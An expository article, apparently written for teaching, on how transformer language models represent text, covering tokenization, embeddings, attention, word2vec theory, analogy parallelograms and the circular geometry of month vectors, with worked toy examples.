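# How transformer language models represent text: embeddings, co-occurrence and document boundaries

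## Tokens, vectors and attention

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. During training on a very large body of text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the piece that actually follows a little more probable. Because the network computes only with numbers, each piece of text becomes a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

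Words that appear in similar surroundings in the training text tend to get similar vectors, and those surroundings depend on where documents begin and end. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes training OpenAI's GPT-2 on slightly over 8 million web documents, but a transformer has no built-in unit for a document. It receives one stream of text, so either the training set-up marks where one source stops and another starts, or the model has to infer it. If the last line of a recipe runs straight into the first line of a court judgment, "simmer" and "plaintiff" appear close together in the training text even though they come from unrelated documents.

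GPT-2 is a good example to study because its weights are public and it is small enough to take apart on modest hardware. This section follows the sentence "The river bank flooded" through the model.

### From text to tokens

Before text reaches the neural network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols that the model handles as single units. No list of whole words is ever complete, and using single characters makes the sequence very long. A common compromise is byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*.

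The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of adjacent symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many merges as the developer has chosen. Sennrich and colleagues show this on a dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". After four merges, the vocabulary contains "low" and an "er" that can only appear at the end of a word. The tokenizer can then write "lower", which is not in the dictionary, as "low" plus "er". Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in fragments. Because merges depend on frequency and not grammar, a fragment may have no meaning by itself.

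GPT-2's tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters, so it can encode any string. A base of all Unicode characters would have used more than 130,000 entries before the first merge. Radford and colleagues found that the plain procedure wasted entries on variants like "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they barred merges across character categories, such as letters with punctuation, except for spaces. As a result, "bank" with a space in front and "bank" without one are different tokens. The final vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

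### The embedding matrix

Each token has a number that identifies its row in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each, or about 38.6 million parameters, just under a third of the model's total. These values start out random, and training adjusts them.

The embedding lookup does not depend on context. "Bank" gets the same 768 numbers in a text about rivers as in one about mortgages, so the model can only distinguish the two senses after the lookup.

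### Position

The lookup also loses word order, so the model needs information about position. Attention, the next step, compares vectors two at a time, and without that information it would give the same two vectors the same score whether their tokens were side by side or a page apart.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, adds a second vector to each embedding to represent the token's position. This vector is built from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths. In the paper's experiments, learned position vectors gave nearly identical results. GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, stored in a table with one row for each of the 1,024 positions in its context, the longest stretch of text it can process at once. Its first layer receives the sum of each token's vector and its position vector.

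Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of modern transformers. The method rotates the vectors that attention compares, rather than adding anything to the embedding. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, without changing its length. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees per token. An arrow at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and one at position 5 by 50, so the angle between them changes by 20 degrees. At positions 107 and 105, it also changes by 20 degrees. The comparison therefore depends on the distance between the tokens, not on their absolute positions. The angle per token varies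 between pairs, from one radian down to roughly a ten-thousandth of that.

With either method, the count runs along the sequence and continues from the last token of one document to the first token of the next, unless a developer resets it.

### Attention and the causal mask

Up to this point, each token's vector contains no information from the other tokens. Attention is the step that passes information between positions. Vaswani and colleagues built their transformer for translation, with an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to produce the translation one token at a time. GPT-2 and many later language models keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only".

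The calculation uses the dot product of two vectors, which is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. For vectors of given lengths, the dot product is largest when they point in the same direction, and it is zero when they are at right angles.

An attention layer multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for the pair. The scores decide how much of each token's value goes into the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, writes the whole step in one line:

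$$\mathrm{Attn}(H)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

Here H holds the current vectors, one row per token, while Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values that the layer computes from them. The number d_k is the length of a query or key. M is the causal mask:

$$M_{ij}=0 \ \text{ if } j\le i, \qquad M_{ij}=-\infty \ \text{ if } j>i$$

Row i of the matrix inside the brackets contains the scores of token i against every token j. The mask leaves the scores for the token itself and for earlier tokens as they are and sets those for later tokens to minus infinity. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total of the row, which yields positive weights that add up to 1. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get no weight at all. For a single token the output is a weighted average:

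$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j$$

where a_ij is the weight of token j for token i, and v_j is the value of token j.

Dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each key keeps the scores in a usable range. Vaswani and colleagues used queries and keys with 64 entries. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance 64, so scores of 8 or minus 8 are common. Softmax would then put almost all the weight on one token, leaving very small gradients for training. Dividing by 8 brings the typical score back to about 1. A layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

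The causal mask is needed because the model trains on all positions of a sequence at the same time. At "bank" it has to predict "flooded", and without the mask it could copy the answer from the next position. The mask also keeps information from later tokens out of a token's vector. The vector at "bank" can include information from "river" in "the river bank", but not in "the bank of the river", where only later tokens can combine the two. Because the mask blocks only later positions, if developers pack several documents into one training sequence, a token in the last document can attend to all of the earlier ones.

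### One word after two neighbours

A toy example with two numbers per vector shows what attention does to an ambiguous word. Let the embedding of "river" be (1, 0), "savings" (0, 1) and "bank" (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them. The example has one attention head, whose values are the vectors themselves, and leaves out position and all other tokens. Suppose "bank" puts a weight of 0.6 on the word before it and 0.4 on itself, which happens when the previous word's score is about 0.41 higher than its own.

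After "river" the attention output is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.2). The layer adds this output to the existing vector.

| | "river bank" | "savings bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "bank" | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Attention output at "bank" | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Hidden state at "bank" | (1.3, 0.7) | (0.7, 1.3) |

The bottom row shows the hidden state, the vector at one token's position after a given layer. The embedding of "bank" is the same in both columns, but its hidden state differs. Many papers use "embedding" for both, so a claim about one is easy to mistake for a claim about the other.

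### The residual stream and the prediction

Real layers add their output to their input in the same way. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers. Each consists of an attention step and a feed-forward network, a small network that processes every position separately with the same weights. Both add their results to a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding, the output of every layer so far and, in GPT-2, the position vector. A component that a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

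Only the attention heads move information between positions. The residual stream at "bank" may therefore hold much information about other tokens, and Elhage and colleagues believe that part of it is often reserved for this. That is one reason they avoid calling these vectors "embeddings". The hidden state at "bank" is a record of the text up to and including that word, and the word's meaning is only part of it.

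The last layer is followed by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final hidden state with each vector gives that token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the toy model's vocabulary has only two tokens, "flooded" with the output vector (1, 0) and "account" with (0, 1). After "river bank", their scores are 1.3 and 0.7, which makes "flooded" 65% probable. After "savings bank", "account" is 65% probable. Vaswani and colleagues used the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but some other models use separate ones.

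A transformer with no layers looks up a token's embedding and passes it directly to the unembedding, with no access to any other token. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best such a model can do is reproduce how often each token follows each other token, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". A full transformer still contains this direct path, because the embedding remains part of the sum passed to the unembedding. So even without any contribution from attention, training pushes the embedding and unembedding matrices towards statistics about which words appear next to each other.

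### The distributional hypothesis

A language model trained only on text must get whatever its vectors hold about "bank" from the words around it. Linguists had considered whether those words could be enough long before anyone could test this with neural networks. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, asked whether language has a distributional structure, where an element's distribution means all the environments in which it occurs. The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote the line that textbooks quote, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". The distributional hypothesis, as it is usually stated today, is that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings.

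*What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) argues from the original texts that Harris and Firth meant rather different things. Harris considered only linguistic forms and their relations to each other, while Firth's "company" also included the wider context in which people use words. A model that learns from text alone is limited to the forms and relations that Harris studied.

The hypothesis is also imprecise. Words with similar meanings plausibly occur in similar places, but word vectors rely on the reverse inference, from similar places to similar meanings. That inference has well-known exceptions, such as "hot" and "cold", which have opposite meanings but fit into nearly all the same sentences.

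A word's company is usually measured with a co-occurrence window, a fixed number of words on either side. In "the river bank flooded after the storm", with a window of two, "bank" co-occurs with "the", "river", "flooded" and "after", but not with "storm". Counting these pairs across a whole body of text produces a table with one row for each word. Very common words dominate the raw counts, so researchers often use pointwise mutual information instead, which is the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance. Two words can have similar rows without ever appearing together. "Physician" and "doctor" may seldom share a sentence, because a writer picks one or the other, but both appear near "patient" and "hospital".

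### Tools for studying the vectors

People can't interpret 768 numbers just by looking at them, so researchers use a few standard tools. Most of these tools also work on vectors as small as the two hidden states of "bank", (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3).

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix rescales without turning. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which points in the same direction and is three times as long, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. The vector (1, 0) is not an eigenvector, because the matrix sends it to (2, 1), which points in a different direction.

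The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The two hidden states of "bank" differ only along the direction (1, −1), so this is their first principal component, and it accounts for all of their variation. Elhage and colleagues applied the method to embeddings and unembeddings and found that, in models with long vectors, these occupied a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for what the layers add.

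Principal components come from the vectors alone. For a linear probe, the researcher chooses a property in advance and fits a linear function to predict it from the vectors. Here, the first number minus the second distinguishes the senses of "bank", giving 0.6 after "river" and −0.6 after "savings". The embedding of "bank" gives 0, which doesn't indicate either sense. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a probe that predicts from a hidden state whether a text is positive or negative. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

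Researchers use an intervention to test whether a model relies on the information in a hidden state. They change the state and check whether the output changes as predicted. Replacing (1.3, 0.7) with (0.7, 1.3) while the toy model processes "river bank" lowers the probability of "flooded" from 65% to 35%. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same operation on real prompts, where one copies a hidden state between a text where the answer is "Paris" and a text where it is "Rome" and checks whether the answer changes.

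### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers use mathematical theory, training experiments and measurements of trained models to study how training text shapes these vectors. To explain why a pattern should appear, theorists derive the vectors that a given table of co-occurrence counts must produce in a simplified model. The models simple enough to solve this way are usually far simpler than GPT-2.

To test whether a feature of the text causes a change in the model, researchers alter which words occur together, or how documents share a training sequence, then train again and compare the results. Each comparison requires at least one extra training run, so the models tend to be small.

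Researchers can take measurements on much larger models, because others have already trained them. Principal components and probes show what the hidden states contain, and interventions show which parts of that content the output depends on. Neither approach alone can establish which feature of the training text produced that content.

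## Theory: how co-occurrence counts determine word vectors

Theorists can now calculate the vectors that the simplest word-vector models learn from a table of co-occurrence counts, without training a model. These models have no layers and no attention. Each word has one or two vectors, and training only uses pairs of words that occur near each other, so the frequency of each pair is all the model can learn from a text. Each vector has far fewer entries than a row of the full table of pairs, so the model can only store a compressed version of the table. Most of the theory is about which information the compressed version keeps.

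### Latent semantic analysis

The idea of compressing such a table is older than word2vec and GPT-2. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trace it back at least to latent semantic analysis, which Deerwester and colleagues described in 1990. This method applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to a table with one row per word and one column per document. SVD is related to the eigenvector calculation, but it also works when rows and columns stand for different things. It splits the table into simple patterns and ranks them by strength. Each pattern has a score for every word and every document, and a word's scores on the strongest patterns become its vector.

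Document boundaries define the columns of this table. Later methods such as word2vec instead count neighbours within a window, so a document boundary affects them only if the window stops there.

### word2vec and pointwise mutual information

word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, never builds a table. It moves through the text, takes each word together with a neighbour inside the window, and makes up k false pairs by combining the same word with random ones. The model has to tell real pairs from false ones. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the centre of the window and one for when it is the neighbour. The model takes the dot product x of the two words' vectors and computes 1/(1 + e^(−x)) as the probability that the pair is real.

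Levy and Goldberg (2014) worked out what the dot products must be when the guesses are as good as possible, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. Suppose a text yields 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of which are "river" with the neighbour "flooded", and each of these two words makes up a quarter of the text. Among 10,000 random pairs, about 625 would be the same combination. With one false pair for every real one (k = 1), the combination appears about 1,625 times in training, and 1,000 of those are real. The best guess is therefore a 1,000/1,625, or 62%, chance that the pair is real, which is odds of 1.6 to 1. Since the formula above gives odds of e^x for a dot product x, the best dot product is log 1.6 = 0.47.

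For any word w and neighbour c, the same calculation gives

$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}-\log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair. Extra false pairs lower every dot product by the same amount. With k = 5, the dot product for "river" and "flooded" is 0.47 − 1.61 = −1.14. Training word2vec therefore amounts to factorizing a table of shifted PMI values, or writing it as the product of two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors.

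The derivation assumes that each dot product can reach its best value independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, and so about 36 billion pairs, but their word2vec models had only 100 to 1,000 numbers per vector. With vectors that short, some dot products can't reach their best values. The resulting loss is larger for pairs the model trains on more often, so word2vec fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. Levy and Goldberg had no formula for the resulting vectors.

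Their experiments suggest that the choice of compression matters a lot. They also tried SVD, which treats all cells of the table alike. Because PMI is minus infinity for a pair that never occurs, they first replaced all negative values with zeros. On grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", the best word2vec model got 62.7% right and the best SVD model 44.8%, although SVD was slightly better at ranking word pairs by similarity. A near-optimal loss on word2vec's training task doesn't guarantee good analogies, since the table with zeros but no compression came within a ten-thousandth of a percent of the optimal loss and got only 46.6% right.

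### The table that training compresses

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a formula for the vectors by simplifying word2vec. They give each word a single vector for both roles. They replace the loss with the quadratic curve that matches it near zero, which is where the dot products start if the initial vectors are small. They also weight the pairs so that every cell of the table counts equally. If P_ij is the probability of a pair and P_iP_j is the probability expected by chance, the loss for that pair, apart from its weight, is

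$$P_{ij}\left(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\right)+P_iP_j\left(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\right)$$

The first part pushes the dot product x up and the second pushes it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where they balance:

$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}$$

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of the two probabilities. M* is zero for words that occur independently and lies between −2 and 2. For most purposes it is close to PMI, since PMI = M* + M*³/12 plus smaller terms. They differ most for words that almost never occur together, where PMI approaches minus infinity and M* approaches −2.

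Because all cells count equally, the total loss is proportional to the sum of squared differences between the dot products and M*, plus a constant. A standard theorem of linear algebra then gives the best fit for vectors with d entries. It uses the d largest eigenvalues of M*, and entry μ of word i's vector is

$$W_{i\mu}=\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_{i\mu}$$

where λ_μ is the eigenvalue and φ_μ its eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Rotating all the word vectors together gives an equally good fit, because the dot products stay the same. The d largest eigenvalues must not be negative, but this is easy to satisfy in practice. Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia table, with 10,000 words, had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, and their vectors had only 200 entries.

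### An example with four words

Suppose a text uses only four words, "river", "flooded", "savings" and "account", each with probability 1/4. The first two form one cluster and the last two another. A pair within a cluster has probability 0.1, including a word paired with another occurrence of itself, and a pair across clusters has probability 0.025. Each row in the table of pair probabilities adds up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.25, the probability of that row's word. If the words were independent, every pair would have probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625.

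Within a cluster, M* is (0.1 − 0.0625) / ½(0.1 + 0.0625) = 0.0375 / 0.08125 = 0.46. Across clusters it is −0.0375 / 0.04375 = −0.86. (PMI would be 0.47 and −0.92.)

| M* | river | flooded | savings | account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| flooded | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| savings | −0.86 | −0.86 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| account | −0.86 | −0.86 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Multiplying this table by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 0.46 + 0.46 + 0.86 + 0.86 = 2.64 in the first two entries and −2.64 in the last two. So (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.64, and dividing it by 2 scales it to length 1. If each word's vector has a single entry, the formula gives √2.64 × ½ = 0.81 for "river" and "flooded" and −0.81 for "savings" and "account", so the counts are enough to separate the words into two topics.

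The dot products are 0.66 within a cluster and −0.66 across clusters, each about 0.2 higher than the corresponding entry of M*. Adding dimensions to the vectors wouldn't reduce this error, because the other three eigenvalues of M* are 0, 0 and −0.79. The error comes from the negative eigenvalue, which a model with a single vector per word can't reproduce.

The example also shows roughly what happens when the window runs across document boundaries. If the documents come in random order, the last words of one and the first words of the next pair up more or less by chance. Suppose a tenth of all pairs are of this kind. The probability within a cluster falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.0625 = 0.096, and the probability across clusters rises to 0.029. The clusters move in from ±0.81 to ±0.76, but the pattern is the same. As long as neighbouring documents are unrelated, these pairs weaken the structure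 without adding any. A tenth is also much higher than the likely share in practice. The articles in Karkada and colleagues' training text average about 1,270 words, so with their window of 32 neighbours only about one pair in a hundred would cross a boundary, even if nothing stopped the window there.

### Learning one direction at a time

Karkada and colleagues also solved for the course of training. If the vectors start out small and already line up with the eigenvectors of M*, each direction grows independently of the others, and its squared strength follows an S-shaped curve:

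$$s_k^2(t)=\frac{s_k^2(0)}{e^{-\lambda_k t}+\frac{s_k^2(0)}{\lambda_k}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\right)}$$

The curve starts at s_k²(0) and levels off at the eigenvalue λ_k. The rise takes about ln(λ_k / s_k²(0)) / λ_k units of time, so the model learns directions with larger eigenvalues first. With a starting value of 0.0001, the direction in the four-word example would need about 3.9 units of time, and a direction with a quarter of that eigenvalue would need 13.3. The model learns the broadest divisions in the table before the finer ones, and stopping early has much the same effect as using shorter vectors.

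The best-fit result and the curve for an already aligned start are both fully proved. For a random start with very small vectors, Karkada and colleagues derive the same behaviour by dropping terms that become negligible, and they conjecture that this argument can be made rigorous.

To find out how much their simplifications matter, they trained the simplified model and ordinary word2vec on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. In both, the words closest to the first principal component were personal names like "jones" and "scott", those closest to the second were about government, and those closest to the third about geography. By the hundredth component the nearest words had no obvious theme. The Google analogy test, a standard set of questions like "man is to woman as king is to what?", gave these scores:

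| Source of the vectors | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model | 65.1% |
| Eigenvectors of M*, no training | 66.3% |
| PMI with negative values set to zero, no training | 50.6% |
| PMI, no training | 8.4% |

The collapse in the last row occurs even though M* and PMI are close for most word pairs. A least-squares fit to PMI uses up its capacity on the huge negative values of word pairs that almost never occur together, whereas M* never goes below −2. The theory covers only models with one vector per word, and Karkada and colleagues did not test it at the scale of the best current systems.

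### Why analogies form parallelograms

Word vectors became famous because subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is often "queen". The vectors for these four words are roughly the corners of a parallelogram.

In one explanation, the parallelogram follows if switching from "king" to "queen" changes the probability of every other word appearing nearby by the same factor as switching from "man" to "woman", and the vectors reproduce the whole PMI table. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) credits Allen and Hospedales (2019) with a related result for vectors that are linear projections of the PMI table. This leaves open why the factors should match and how many dimensions the vectors need. Some theorists answered by assuming that words are points in a perfectly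 symmetric space and that a text follows a random walk through it, so that nearby words occur together. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that the PMI table would then have many identical eigenvalues, whereas the eigenvalues they measured on Wikipedia are widely spread.

One model represents each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. For any two words, each attribute contributes a factor that depends only on whether each word has it. Multiplying these factors gives the probability that the two words co-occur, divided by the probability expected by chance.

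Suppose "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" differ only in royalty and gender, and both values of each attribute are equally common. If two words agree on royalty, the rate at which they occur together by chance is multiplied by 1.6, and if they differ, by 0.4, the same ratios as in the earlier four-word example. Gender has a weaker effect, with factors of 1.2 for agreement and 0.8 for difference. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as by chance. "King" and "woman" differ in both attributes, so they occur together 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 times as often as by chance.

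PMI is a logarithm, so it turns the product of factors into a sum, with one term per attribute. Apart from a constant that all four words share, each attribute gets its own coordinate:

- king: (0.83, −0.45)
- queen: (0.83, 0.45)
- man: (−0.83, −0.45)
- woman: (−0.83, 0.45)

King − man + woman is (0.83, 0.45), exactly the vector of "queen". Korchinski and colleagues prove that, in the noiseless model, the analogy holds for any number of attributes and any strengths, provided that the vectors come from the PMI table and have enough entries to hold all the attributes.

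Without the logarithm it can fail. The table of plain ratios has another eigenvector, for the combination of royalty and gender, which puts "queen" and "man" on one side and "king" and "woman" on the other. The eigenvalues for this example are:

| Eigenvector | Plain ratios | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal or not | 2.40 | 2.61 | 2.77 |
| Feminine or masculine | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Combination of the two | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0 |

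With plain ratios and vectors long enough to include the combination, king − man + woman lands closer to "king" than to "queen". The combination almost vanishes with M*, so vectors from M* form nearly exact parallelograms.

Korchinski and colleagues compared the model's predictions with Wikipedia data, using 19,544 analogy questions and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. As the model predicts, vectors built from log ratios did better than vectors built from plain ratios, and their accuracy rose with vector length before levelling off. The analogy structure is also robust to noise, because the eigenvalues that carry the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, while random noise in the table grows only with the square root of that number. When the researchers added noise to a simulation with 12 attributes and kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words, the analogies still worked very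 well. This also explains why analogies still work after the word pairs that express them are removed.

This result depends mainly on the assumption that attributes are independent. If their effects multiply, the logarithm turns the products into sums, which makes parallelograms hard to avoid. It is still unclear how well real words fit this model. Korchinski and colleagues note that it is too simple for words with several meanings, such as "bank", and for attributes that only make sense within a category. The parallelograms in real data are also only approximate. Karkada and colleagues found that the differences between many verb forms, such as "went" minus "going", share a common direction, built mostly from a few leading eigenvectors, but also contain a good deal of noise. Lengthening the vectors eventually adds more noise than signal. "Tokyo" can still be the nearest word to Japan + Paris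 − France, because all the words lie further apart in longer vectors and fewer of them are close to the result.

### From word pairs to whole contexts

A transformer is trained on a different table. Its score for token z after a whole context c is the dot product of the hidden state h_c and the unembedding vector u_z. If every dot product could take any value, the training loss would be lowest when the predicted probabilities matched how often each token follows that context:

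$$h_c\cdot u_z=\log P(z\mid c)+b_c$$

The number b_c is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the softmax. The target closely resembles word2vec's, since log P(z | c) equals the PMI of token and context plus log P(z). Levy and Goldberg had already found that noise-contrastive estimation, another way of training word vectors, has a similar table of log-probabilities, minus log k, as its target. Their table has one column for each neighbouring word, whereas a transformer's has one for each context, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion contexts of just two tokens.

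Most long contexts occur only once in the training text. The token that follows such a context has an observed probability of 1, and every other token has a probability of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which the scores can never reach, so they keep growing in magnitude if training continues for long enough. Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore study the direction in which the vectors grow. They start from a table with a 1 wherever a token follows a context in the training text and a 0 everywhere else, then subtract each column's average.

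Zhao and Thrampoulidis build on a 2024 proof by Zhao and colleagues. The proof treats each context's hidden state as a vector that training can set to anything, adds a small penalty on vector size, and lets that penalty shrink to zero. In that limit, the directions of the token and context vectors come from the SVD of a matrix that depends only on the table of ones and zeros. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the centred table in place of that matrix. This substitution is proved for symmetric cases and otherwise rests on experiments. Using a simpler squared loss, they also argue that training learns stronger patterns first, as in word2vec-like models.

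They illustrate this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern in the table separates plants from animals, and the next strongest separates mammals from other animals. These groups emerge without labelled categories because words that can complete the same sentences have similar rows.

The limit that Zhao and Thrampoulidis study depends on which continuations occur at all, whereas word2vec theory depends on how often words co-occur. Their result therefore doesn't simply extend the word2vec result to longer contexts. In the four-word example, the two clusters exist only in the frequencies, because every pair occurs at least once. A table of ones and zeros would contain only ones, and subtracting the averages would leave only zeros.

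The proof also needs vectors with at least as many entries as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and the smallest GPT-2's vectors have far fewer. Its hidden states also can't vary independently, because the same layers compute all of them. Changing the weights to improve the prediction after "the river bank" also changes the hidden state after "the muddy river bank". Deep transformers have no counterpart to the formula that turns M* into word2vec vectors. Karkada and colleagues point out that next-token prediction involves a table with one dimension for every position in the context, and they conjecture that a general theory will have to explain how models learn such large and mostly empty tables.

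For transformers, the claim that pair counts shape the vectors is an analogy with some support. First, Elhage and colleagues described a direct path from embedding to unembedding, which pushes those two matrices towards counts of adjacent tokens. Second, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, cite several studies in which language models learned simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, and suggest that later learning builds on the simple ones.

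There is also evidence of similar geometry in large language models. Korchinski and colleagues cite *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) among the works on concepts that correspond to directions in these models, as gender does in the parallelogram. Karkada and colleagues (2026) derive a circle of months from M* and find a similar one inside a large language model. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, report a close match for trees of categories in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. In the two 2026 papers, the proofs apply to word embeddings, and the match with the transformer is an observation.

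## Theory: why months form circles and categories form trees

The parallelogram of "king" and "queen" comes from attributes with two values. Other words differ by their place in a sequence or hierarchy. March comes before April, 1914 before 1918, and an owl is a kind of bird, which is a kind of animal. Two papers from 2026 use the leading eigenvectors of M*, the table of co-occurrence relative to chance, to derive the vectors that such words should have. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the arrangement of the months depends only on the entries of M* for pairs of months.

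Karkada and colleagues (2026) assume that the co-occurrence of two months, corrected for how common each word is, depends only on the interval between them, so January and March have the same value as June and August. They call this translation symmetry because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change this value.

### Four seasons on a circle

For example, suppose M* is 0.6 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.2 for opposite ones.

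| M* | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| spring | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| summer | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| autumn | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

The vectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are both eigenvectors of the table with eigenvalue 0.8, because multiplying the table by either one gives 0.8 times that vector. The entries of the first are the cosines of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the entries of the second are the sines, so together they put the seasons on a circle. If we scale each vector to length 1 and multiply it by √0.8, winter is at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63).

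The two remaining eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The first adds the same number to every season, so it drops out of the principal components, which measure variation around the average. The second, with eigenvalue 0.2, moves winter and summer up by 0.22 and spring and autumn down by 0.22, which bends the flat ring into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues show the same saddle for the months in a plot they call "Calendar Pringles".

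The pattern holds for any number of evenly spaced words on a loop. Multiplying a vector by a circulant matrix replaces each entry with a weighted sum of the vector's entries, using the same weights at every position on the loop. If the vector is a wave, the result is a sum of shifted copies of that wave, which is a wave of the same frequency. The weights are the same in both directions around the loop, so the peaks stay in place and only the height changes, which makes every such wave an eigenvector. With twelve months, the waves can repeat between one and six times a year.

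### Why the slow waves dominate

The height of each wave depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the interval grows. On English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found a roughly exponential decline. They place the words on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes the year 2 units long, and model M* at interval Δ as

$$C(\Delta)=\sum_{m}e^{-|\Delta+2m|/\sigma}$$

The sum runs over all whole numbers m, because an article that mentions April and January may mean the January before or the one after. A larger σ means a slower decline. With many evenly spaced words, and apart from an overall scale, the wave that repeats n times a year has the squared amplitude

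$$a_n^2=\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$$

For σ = 1, the first three values are about 0.18, 0.05 and 0.02. The squared amplitudes of all the waves add up to 0.31, so the yearly wave accounts for 59% of the variation among the months. That is why a plot of the first two principal components shows a circle, while the faster waves appear as ripples in later components. But the circle depends on co-occurrence declining gradually. With σ = 0.1, where co-occurrence falls by a factor of e every 18 days, the values are 0.18, 0.14 and 0.11, and the yearly wave hardly stands out.

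To check this with smaller steps, the researchers joined phrases like "January 1" into single words, which gave them 365 dates. Plotting one component against another produced Lissajous curves, the looped figures traced by a point oscillating in two perpendicular directions at once. The curves had the frequencies and relative sizes that the formula predicts.

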